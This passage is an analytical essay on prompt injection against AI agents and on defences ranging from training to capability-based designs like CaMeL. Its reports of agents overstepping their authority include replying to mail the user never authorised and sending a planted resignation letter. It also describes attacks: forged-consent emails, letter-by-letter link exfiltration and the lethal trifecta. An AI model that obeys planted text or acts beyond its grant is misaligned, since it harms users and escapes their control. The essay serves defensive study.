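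*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides better evidence. Developers wrap each part of a model's input in tags that mark it as coming from the user, a tool or another source. The researchers put each passage of ordinary web text inside five different tags in turn, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal states. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only from the tag's effect on those states.

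They next took users' messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside tool tags, as if the text had come from a web page. The four open models tested still represented text that sounded like a user as the user's own words, despite the tool tags. The classifier gave the messages an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent of being the user's words, and at most 20 per cent of being tool output.

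This confusion also predicted successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attack worked 2 per cent of the time when the classifier rated the planted command least like the user's words, and 70 per cent of the time when it rated the command most like them. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly memorise known attacks and do not track where text comes from. Their results make the theorem's assumption credible for the models they tested, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters, but larger models may behave differently.

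Even with that assumption, the theorem shows only that there is no guarantee, and it gives no failure rate. It is compatible with an agent that an attacker can hijack once in a billion attempts and with one that an attacker can hijack in half of all attempts. The proof also ends with an invalid step. It shows that training on some wordings does not guarantee the same behaviour on others, then concludes that the behaviour must differ, which does not follow. The paper's discussion section makes only the weaker claim that no guarantee exists.

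Semantic-faithful control also differs slightly from safety from injection. An agent that forwarded its user's mail whenever an email contained a request to do so, however worded, would satisfy the definition, because its behaviour would depend only on the email's meaning. An agent would violate the definition if rewording an email raised its chance of forwarding the mail from one in a billion to two in a billion. In the paper's trial, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five kinds of attack. The attacks changed the length and phrasing of the replies, but the paper acknowledges that this does not count as a violation under its strict definition.

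The paper also exempts systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, block attention between the two, or leave permissions to software outside the model. Like the optimists, it compares prompt injection to memory corruption and predicts that layers of defence will contain it. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether attacks can become rare than about whether anyone can certify an agent as safe while the model controls the agent's permissions.

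### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI researchers have tried to teach models to distinguish instructions by their source, which the models' design does not do. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes that the developer's instructions override the user's, and that the user's override anything in a web page or tool result.

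The researchers taught the model this ranking by planting instructions in search results and training it to answer as it would have without them. They could not train it to ignore every lower-ranked instruction, because some are harmless, such as a customer asking a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish. The paper concedes that a model that ignored all such requests would be much less useful. The researchers still treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as hostile. When they applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo, its defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63 per cent, but it also refused some harmless requests.

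Two years later, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defined exactly how the ranking should work. The procedure starts with all possible replies and goes through the instructions from highest rank to lowest, keeping only the replies that satisfy each one. If an instruction would leave no replies, the model should ignore it. For example, if the developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's lower-ranked request.

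Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against an attacking model, much as OpenAI had done for Atlas. They then paid 127 people to attack the result, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and in 11.7 per cent against the trained version, despite averaging 52 attempts. Adding a second model to check the replies reduced the success rate to 7.1 per cent, with an average of 43 attempts. Most of the tasks were simple conflicts, such as guarding a password or avoiding a banned word, so the figures do not show how often someone could hijack a working agent. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the improved one, and the attacking model's success rate rose during training.

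Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, noticed that most earlier training had shown models only the correct response. They instead supplied two responses to each attacked input and trained the model to prefer the one that did the user's task over the one that obeyed the planted text. Hand-written attacks then failed completely. Attacks optimised by computer, with full access to the model's internals, mostly succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

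*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) improved on the *SecAlign* recipe, but the resulting model remained vulnerable to stronger attacks. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it on 28.9 per cent of examples, compared with 99.4 per cent for the undefended model. But an attacking model trained specifically against the defence succeeded on 94.0 per cent, close to the 97.9 per cent it achieved with no defence. The new method in *SecOPD* reduced the trained attacker's success rate to 9.0 per cent. *SecPO* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 89.6 to 10.5 per cent, averaged over three adaptive attacks that made either 10 or 800 attempts per example.

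These results give some support to each side. *Meta-SecAlign* looked strong until someone built an attacker specifically for it, as one would expect if the model had learned patterns rather than a boundary. But its successors withstand about nine in ten attacks from the same kind of attacker, which is substantial progress. Training may also be less difficult than the finite-coverage argument implies. Damianakis and Psounis find that attackers usually combine several techniques based on only a few basic mechanisms, so a model that learned to resist those mechanisms could handle many wordings it had never seen.

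### Marking data inside the model

An attacker can imitate the text markers meant to separate instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore calls such markers useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, and lists ways to build the separation into the model itself. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues had already tried one of these ways in *ASIDE* (2025).

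One method changes the embedding of every token that the surrounding software classes as data. It takes the numbers in each embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "send" then has a different embedding in an email than in an instruction. An attacker who controls only the words of the email cannot undo the rotation.

The researchers trained six small models with this change on ordinary instructions, without showing them any attacks, and then ran four tests of indirect injection. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent in one test and from 15.3 to 8.8 per cent in another. In the two hardest tests, it fell from about 45 per cent to 28 per cent in one and 36 per cent in the other. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the planted text the embeddings of an instruction, and one of the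 models obeyed it almost twice as often.

Pant and colleagues cite *ASIDE* as an example of the separation that their theorem calls for, but attacks on ASIDE models still worked. In the one model that Zverev and colleagues examined most closely, a classifier could tell instructions from data with 100 per cent accuracy from the first layer, so the error P in the guessing game was zero on those texts. A model can therefore carry information about where a text came from and still follow instructions in it.

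The same kind of classifier also became reliable in ordinary models after several layers. This seems somewhat at odds with the confusion that Ye and colleagues found, although the two groups used different texts and labels. *ASIDE* might work better combined with training against attacks. Its tests covered single exchanges, whereas an agent reads and acts over many rounds.

### The refund that "has been approved"

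Even if engineers solved all this and a model never mistook data for an instruction, false data could still mislead it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that such data can corrupt the inputs to an agent's tools even when the agent obeys no outside instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base a different impossibility argument on this problem in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026).

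Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the idea from sharing information to taking actions.

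In their example, an agent receives an email asking for a travel refund and saying that the request "has been approved by the department head". The agent needs factual claims like this to do its job. It should pay the refund if the department head did approve it, but not if the sender invented the approval. Suppose the agent cannot check, so the two situations look identical to it.

If the agent pays with probability *p* on reading this email, it makes a mistake with probability *p* when the approval is false and 1 − *p* when it is genuine. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them must be a half or more. Making the agent more cautious by lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the share of fraudulent claims it pays from 90 to 10 per cent, but raises the share of honest claims it blocks from 10 to 90 per cent.

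The mathematics is simple and correct, but it does not show how much harm results. If one such email in a thousand is fraudulent, an agent that always pays makes one mistake, and one that never pays makes 999. Most companies would accept the single fraud if the refunds were small, but they could not count on that ratio, because fraudsters who learned that the agent always pays would send more claims.

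The proof applies only if the two situations look the same. The paper acknowledges that it does not prove such a pair exists in every deployment, though it predicts that the problem will grow as agents become more autonomous. The proof does not refer to language models, so it applies equally to a conventional program or an accounts clerk with the same email and no way to check it. David C's argument would not apply to a new kind of model with separate channels for instructions and data, but this proof still would. A way to check approvals would resolve the refund case, but the model would remain just as prone to confusing instructions with data.

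### What agents did with false claims

The paper's experiments test how current agents handle such claims. They used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had authority to reply. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine.

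Two detectors made by Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at picking out the false claims. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless email, so random guessing would score 0.5. The test was nearly impossible for these detectors because they look for the language of known attacks and were given only the email, while the user's authorisation was in a separate instruction. The result shows that detectors of this kind miss false claims of authority, but not that they fail at what they were designed to do.

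Training against injection did not help either. An agent built on Llama 3.3 70B was told only to summarise the user's mail, but it replied to 54.0 per cent of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8 per cent of those that made no such claim. *Meta-SecAlign*, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2 and 85.1 per cent. The false claim made little difference to either model. Their main failure was going beyond the user's request, which the defended model did more often. The researchers suggest that its training may have addressed the form of known attacks but not judgements about permission.

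In a stronger test on 150 sampled scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to deceive an assistant running on the same model. The user had again not authorised any reply. The attacker had up to three separate runs per scenario, each of up to 15 rounds, and a third model gave it feedback after every failure. It succeeded in 96.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent (one in 150) for the unrefined emails. Most of the successful emails contained forged evidence that the user had already consented. The best of them also worked unchanged on other companies' models, in 63.3 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro.

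The setting favoured the attacker, who knew the assistant's standing instructions, which told it to act without asking the user whenever it judged a reply appropriate. The result supports David C's argument at least as much as the paper's own, because the assistant mistook forged consent in an email for the user's own word. An agent that accepted permission only from what its user typed would have resisted these attacks, but it would also have ignored genuine approvals that came by email.

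Other experiments, which involved no attacker, gave more hopeful results. In 300 scenarios, a user gave an agent authority over one kind of task, and someone later asked it for something outside that authority. The agent received this request either straight away or after handling between one and ten legitimate requests. After legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7.0 per cent of the improper ones, compared with 29.9 per cent without them. The rate fell from 36.2 to 24.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 32.2 to 24.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. All three models still carried out more than nine in ten of the proper requests.

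An explicit rule helped even more. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for an internal action, which the user had authorised, and a message to an outsider, which the user had not authorised. Without a stated rule, GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added a rule that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

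A large part of the failure came from missing information, which users and developers can supply without redesigning the model. The gains from supplying it may shrink under attack, because an adversary could shape the early history to make a later request look normal.

### Checking claims, and the comparison with people

Agents can often verify what they read. If the company records approvals in its finance system, the agent can look up the refund and tell an honest request from a fraudulent one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also mention verifying the sender's identity cryptographically and asking the user.

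Each method covers only some claims. A signature shows who sent an email but not whether its contents are true. A finance system can confirm an approval, but not a claim that an important client will leave unless the agent agrees to a meeting today. Asking the user works for more claims but makes the agent less autonomous, and OpenClaw's users switched such questions off. The size of the trade-off depends on the agent's work. A company loses little if its agent pays only refunds that are on record, since many companies hold their staff to the same rule. But an assistant that handles all of someone's correspondence can check few of the claims it reads against a record.

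The most practical reply, which underlies OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams, is that people can be confused too, and companies still employ them. On this view, an agent need not be impossible to deceive, as long as it does no worse than the person who would otherwise do the job.

The experiments cannot show whether the assistant was easier to deceive than a clerk. The authors specified that the false claims in their paired emails "would fool a careful human reader", but they did not report testing them on people. Without a human error rate for the same emails, a success rate of 96.7 per cent shows only that the assistant was easy to deceive.

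Ye and colleagues' findings suggest one difference between people and models. A clerk may believe a letter that reads "this is your manager speaking", but still knows that the words came by post. The models in the study did not fully separate the claimed source of a text from its actual source. Simply stating that the following text came from the user made it look more like the user's words inside the model.

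Measures designed for human operators can also fail when an agent does the work, according to a talk by Ariel Fogel of the firm Pillar Security, reported in Poireault (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands they needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of the restricted environment meant to contain the agent.

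## The case that access and autonomy are themselves the risk

Some critics argue that the access and freedom to act unsupervised that make an agent useful also determine how much damage a failure can do, whether the cause is an attacker, a misreading or a bug in the harness. Even if the model never mistook an email for an order, the agent would still have access to its user's mailbox.

Better models might not reduce losses if their owners respond by giving them more access. The average loss per task is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose an assistant fails once in 1,000 tasks and loses $100 each time, an average of ten cents a task. A new model fails only once in 10,000 tasks, so its owner trusts it to make payments of $10,000 and loses that amount with each failure. The average loss is now a dollar a task, ten times as much, although the model is ten times as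 reliable. Anthropic's account of its own agents described rarer failures and larger possible damage, but gave no figures that would show whether the average loss had risen or fallen.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An ordinary email assistant has all three. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant claiming that its owner wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from his inbox.

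The theft works only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to data worth stealing, and that data can be sent to the attacker. Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft even if the model follows every planted instruction, but each removal also leaves the email assistant unable to do a different task.

The harness could remove the private data by showing the assistant one incoming message at a time and nothing else from the mailbox. A planted email could then get the assistant to leak only the text of that email. The assistant could still answer a question about opening hours, but it could not search older messages to find out who is covering for the user next week.

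The harness could remove the untrusted content by showing the assistant only what the user has written. The assistant could then search sent mail and write new messages, but not sort, summarise or answer incoming mail. Letting it read messages from colleagues would restore some of those functions, but it could also let untrusted content back in, because colleagues forward and quote what strangers send them.

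Without any way to send data out, the assistant could still read everything and draft replies for the user to send, but it could no longer answer mail while the user is away. Even the out-of-office reply would need the user's approval, because it goes to anyone who writes in. An attacker could have the assistant put private information in the reply, then send an email to collect it.

Willison considers the last of these the easiest to give up. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It does not stop planted text from influencing the model's answers. Willison approved because ordinary software enforces the limits, and no text can influence it. Stuckey said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and that losing some functions was a tradeoff suited to people at higher risk.

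Finding every way an agent could leak data is difficult. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but even those emails could expose the user's files. An email can contain an image stored on someone else's server, and opening the email makes the user's computer contact that server. An attacker could use the image's address to send that server links for downloading the files.

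Claude's chat assistant could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul found a way around this restriction. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the assistant to find the user's profile by clicking the links letter by letter. The sequence of clicks spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, which also removed a useful function.

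Companies can make such repairs in their own products, but users can recreate the trifecta by connecting tools from different makers. Sometimes a single tool is enough. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read the user's private code, read public bug reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them.

Willison's case depends partly on models' tendency to follow instructions in what they read. A more resistant model would make the combination less dangerous but not safe, because a false claim like the one in the refund email could still mislead it. The trifecta also covers only data theft. The resignation letter case involved no theft of private data, and an assistant that cannot send anything can still delete files.

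Splitting access by task avoids some of the loss, since few tasks need all three capabilities at once. One agent could read strangers' mail with no way to send, while another sent messages on the user's typed instructions. But if the sending agent needs something the reading agent found, the reading agent's summary can pass along the attacker's words. Data theft therefore has a complete remedy, but how much usefulness the user gives up depends on the work. Someone who only wants drafts loses almost nothing, while the main reason for having the assistant disappears if the user wants it to answer mail while they sleep.

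### Hardy's compiler

The idea that access can make a correct program dangerous is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named this problem and illustrated it with a lightly altered true story from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let customers run a shared compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in one of Tymshare's own directories, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the records.

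The obvious checks would not have worked. Customers often had good reasons to name files in other directories, so the compiler could not refuse all such files. It could refuse the billing file by name, but its directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler an extra permission.

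The system's developers first added a command that let the compiler specify, for each file, whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. That would have blocked the customer's request, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the method did not extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

Hardy preferred to fix this with capabilities. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it, so can't give one to the compiler. The compiler holds its own capability for the statistics file and for nothing else in the directory. As with parameterised queries, nobody has to recognise an attack, and customers lose no functions. Hardy reports that systems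 built this way were usually smaller than the ones they replaced.

An agent's harness can grant permissions in the same way. For the out-of-office task, it could have let the assistant read the calendar and save an automatic reply but not send mail, and the assistant could not have sent the resignation letter. But if the user asks the assistant to answer the week's mail, it needs permission to send, and the model chooses the recipients and the wording after reading what strangers wrote. Tymshare's programmers could specify in advance which capability the compiler used for each output, whereas people use agents partly to avoid specifying a task in that much detail. Hardy's precedent therefore suggests that a confused deputy can be fixed in principle, but that the fix becomes harder as the agent's task becomes more open-ended.

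### Levels of autonomy

Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, go further and oppose developing fully autonomous agents at all. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), divides systems built on language models into five levels by how much people leave to the model. The last column of the table gives the errors the researchers expect at each level.

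| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | What an error looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | A factual mistake that a person can easily check and fix |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path | A wrong but reversible action with a clear record |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function, including the inputs | Which functions it carries out | A clear failure, though the repair may need an expert |
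| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | A chain of errors that becomes harder to identify |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing | Action on invented premises that nobody can verify or correct |

Mitchell and colleagues examined how the benefits and risks for fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, change as people hand over control to AI agents. For some values, including efficiency, both grow. For privacy, safety and security, they find that the risks grow. They place the sharpest change between the two highest levels of autonomy. Up to the lower of these, the multi-step agent, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can act in ways its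 developers never foresaw, and might build a process that bypasses a safeguard.

The argument rests on reasoning from product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research. It includes no measured failure rates for the five levels, so the claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible but not quantified. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence about agents that do low-stakes tasks such as tidying a calendar.

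The paper defines "fully autonomous" in two ways, and what the proposal would rule out depends on which one applies. The top level in its table includes any model that creates and runs new code, which coding agents and OpenClaw routinely do. By that definition, companies have already built and sold what the authors say nobody should develop. The introduction limits the term to agents that do this "beyond predefined constraints". That would allow a coding agent inside a well-sealed test environment, and the proposal would then come close to saying that agents need limits they cannot remove.

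The scale also measures autonomy without measuring access. An agent that can write and run any program on an isolated machine with no private files can do less harm than a simple tool call connected to a bank account. The levels would wrongly rank the isolated agent as the greater risk, while Willison's three capabilities would distinguish the two cases.

Mitchell and colleagues say they found no clear benefit in full autonomy, although in their own comparison they credit it with the complete automation of complex processes. If they are right, developers would lose nothing useful by giving it up, and only companies' incentives prevent that. Otherwise, making agents safer means giving up some useful work. The risk may still be removable in either case, because developers could build the semi-autonomous systems the researchers recommend instead.

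### Autonomy as a choice

The best-known reply, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, treats that alternative as the likely outcome. The two computer scientists, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that AI's capabilities will keep increasing but deny that its power must increase too. Organisations decide how much authority to give a system, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect most to demand reliable performance on minor work before trusting it with anything consequential.

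Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Mitchell's group that people should stay in control, but reject the idea that a person should approve every action. They expect that arrangement to fail, either because the reviewer starts approving everything or because a less careful competitor wins the business.

An experiment published by Anthropic in August 2026, and reported by Willison, supports the first prediction. In sessions with 1,053 paid developers, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it. Anthropic says its automatic check would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. The company had an interest in this comparison because it was making the check the default for most of its customers at the time, but the developers' refusal rate is still low.

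Narayanan and Kapoor favour controls that need less constant attention. Engineers can give a system only the access it needs (least privilege), make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit. Monitoring tools can alert a person only when the system's behaviour is unexpected. None of these controls requires a model that cannot be fooled, and they also limit the damage from ordinary mistakes.

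Both authors admit that letting AI handle larger tasks from start to finish will be an "ever-present temptation", and that doing so makes systems harder to understand and control. They think the resulting errors will discourage companies from going too far, and that regulation can address the cases where errors aren't enough. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, outlasted Cruise, which lost its licence after deploying more aggressively, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit.

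The example suits a product whose crashes are visible and easy to blame on the maker. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation systems caused, and neither markets nor regulators did much to correct them. Agents could resemble either, since a company will notice at once if its agent deletes the production database, but someone whose private data leaked through a stranger's hijacked assistant may never learn how it happened. In the case of the gym's waiting list, the agent took a place from someone else and gave it to the user, who therefore had little reason to choose a more restrained agent.

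Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for exceptions, including a company so large that its failure would do catastrophic damage before the market could punish it. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Their essay argues persuasively that autonomy is adjustable. Its prediction that companies will adjust it well is less secure, because engineers already switch off permission checks to get their work done. If the prediction is wrong, the risk will persist because of incentives, even though the technology doesn't require it.

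### Normal accidents

These arguments all consider one agent and the people responsible for it. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how accidents arise from interactions between parts that are each fairly safe.

Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) recounts the accident at Three Mile Island. Two pumps in the cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier blocked the flow, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because its light showed only that the command to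 close had been sent. All of this took thirteen seconds. The operators then followed standard procedure for the problem they thought they had, and cut back the water that the core needed.

Perrow calls such an accident normal because he thinks it follows from two properties of the system. In an interactively complex system, separate small failures can combine in ways that nobody expected. In a tightly coupled one, trouble in one part affects others strongly and too quickly for people to work out what is happening. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow concluded that such accidents "cannot be prevented". He contrasted them with discrete accidents, in which one thing goes wrong and someone fixes it. The reactor's manufacturer said that Three Mile Island was a discrete accident, caused by a failed valve and a mistake by the operators. People who regard agent failures as early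 bugs make the same kind of argument.

By Perrow's test, most of the agent failures described so far were discrete. A single unchecked web address caused OpenClaw's best-known flaw, and a single planted email produced the resignation letter. A failure in a complex system is still discrete if its cause is known. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, examines a Patriot missile battery that failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but specialists already understood the timing error responsible and had written a patch, so the study does not count the failure as a normal accident. Perrow also became stricter about the term. *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) linked that disaster to his theory, but *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) blamed managers who had ignored warnings and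 reserved the term for accidents in which everyone tries hard to be safe.

Groups of agents fit the theory better than single agents do. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, by Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, applies the theory to AI in general. According to a summary of the essay, language models were complex but loosely coupled until OpenAI let them use plug-ins to reach other systems.

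The evidence for interactive complexity comes mostly from experiments. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes populations of 24 to 200 agents that played repeated coordination games and developed shared conventions and biases found in no individual agent. *EAIR* (2026), which classifies failures between companies' agents, cites research on fifteen group-level risks, including conformity and something like collusion, that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent. These results show that agents interact in ways nobody designed, but not that the interactions cause serious accidents.

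Coupling varies with the deployment. A coding agent whose changes wait for a colleague's review is loosely coupled, because there is time to notice a mistake. Coupling is tight when a purchasing agent pays another company's sales agent within seconds, particularly if nobody can reverse the payment. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a larger, hypothetical case set in 2028. A minor bug takes down a major internet provider, and many companies' agents respond by automatically starting servers at other cloud firms. This sets off a worldwide cascade, even though each agent's response is sensible on its own. The scenario meets both of Perrow's conditions.

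Adding more checks may not help much. Perrow argued that backup systems make a plant more complex and encourage people to take risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree and cite the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers approved its fatal launch partly because each joint had a second rubber seal, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. A reviewer agent built on the same model as the agent it supervises has a similar weakness, since the same text may fool both.

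Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that do hazardous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed this safety record to technical expertise, stable procedures, constant attention to small failures, and experienced workers who were allowed to break a foolish rule in a crisis. Some of these factors don't carry over well to AI agents. Companies replace their models every few months, so procedures have little time to become stable, and an agent that breaks a rule it judges foolish is overstepping its authority.

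Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow's theory predicts many accidents in commercial aviation, which has very few. But they don't think air traffic control refutes him, because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Leveson's group concludes that engineers can usually choose how complex and how tightly coupled a system is, though looser designs are often less efficient. Perrow himself recommended building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one would not spread. Although he calls accidents inevitable, his theory mainly supports the claim that making a system safer makes it slower and less convenient. A company can put a delay or a spending limit between its agents and accept slower work.

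That remedy depends on someone designing the whole system. In air traffic control, an authority can set the distance between aircraft. But when one company's purchasing agent deals with another's sales agent, each company controls only its own side, and a company that adds a delay accepts the drawbacks while others share the benefit.

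## The view that the model stays fallible but the system can contain it

A company can't redesign the agents it deals with, but it controls the software around its own. Many security researchers would focus on that software instead of trying to perfect the model. They assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and use ordinary code to limit what the model can do afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that computer security has spent decades protecting systems with unreliable parts. It predicts that the same methods would stop a large share of attacks on agents, once researchers solve several remaining problems.

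This position is compatible with the inseparability theorem, which does not apply to systems where software outside the model controls permissions. The weakness of this approach is that any limit on a fooled agent also limits one that is working properly, which makes the agent less useful.

### Rules that take privileges away

David C recommends a rule from a conversation on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the harness in the resignation-letter attack would have withdrawn the tool for sending mail as soon as the agent opened the stranger's email, since a stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account. Even if the model had obeyed the planted text, it could not have sent anything. But it also could not have saved the out-of-office reply, because a stranger has no right to do that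 either.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. It allows an agent at most two of three abilities within one session: processing untrustworthy input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does. The rule adapts Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers attacks that delete or alter things without stealing data.

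An email assistant therefore has to give up one property, as in Willison's argument. One option Meta suggests is to let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its configuration partway through a task, for example by researching a question on the open web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that an agent working in the background may have nobody to ask. Most of the developers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, which suggests that the first problem is serious. Meta also says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

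### Six design patterns

Both rules restrict the whole agent once it has read a stranger's text. Other designs have one part of the system read such text and a different part decide what to do.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They instead ask what narrower agents can do safely, and describe six design patterns. Each requires that untrusted text cannot trigger an action with harmful consequences.

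| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Any action outside a fixed list, and any feedback from an action to the model | Influence the choice from the list, if the attacker's text is in the user's prompt |
| Plan-then-execute | Adding tool calls after the agent has started reading | Change the inputs to the planned calls, such as the body of an email |
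| Map-reduce | Any output from a model that reads a document except a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Get that one document wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | Untrusted text for the model that has tools, and tools for the model that reads untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | Departing from a program that the model wrote before it read anything untrusted | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
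| Context-minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in the context window after the model has turned it into a request | Influence the request itself |

The map-reduce pattern suits a task such as sending this month's invoices to the accounts department. The system gives each file to a separate model, which can only answer whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file may be sent to the accountants, but it can't make the agent send them anything else. The attacker gains little, since a fake invoice would have had the same result.

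Other tasks fit less well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds and sorts the files on a computer. A fixed list of actions makes it immune to text in the files but removes most of the flexible searching that made a language model worth using. If it commits to a plan that uses only the commands for finding and moving files, an attacker can still use those commands to put sensitive files on a public network drive. A database assistant whose model never sees the results of its queries can't judge whether they answer the user's question.

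### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") is the best-known of these systems. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with capabilities, which are tags that record where every piece of data came from and who may read it.

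Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. One model, here called the planner, turns the request into a short program. In simplified form:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address?", notes, type=Email)
title    = ask_reader("Document Bob wants?", notes, type=Text)
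document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The program then runs as follows:

1. The planner has seen only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools when it writes these lines. It never sees the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the opening line. It stores the text of the notes with a tag that records their source.
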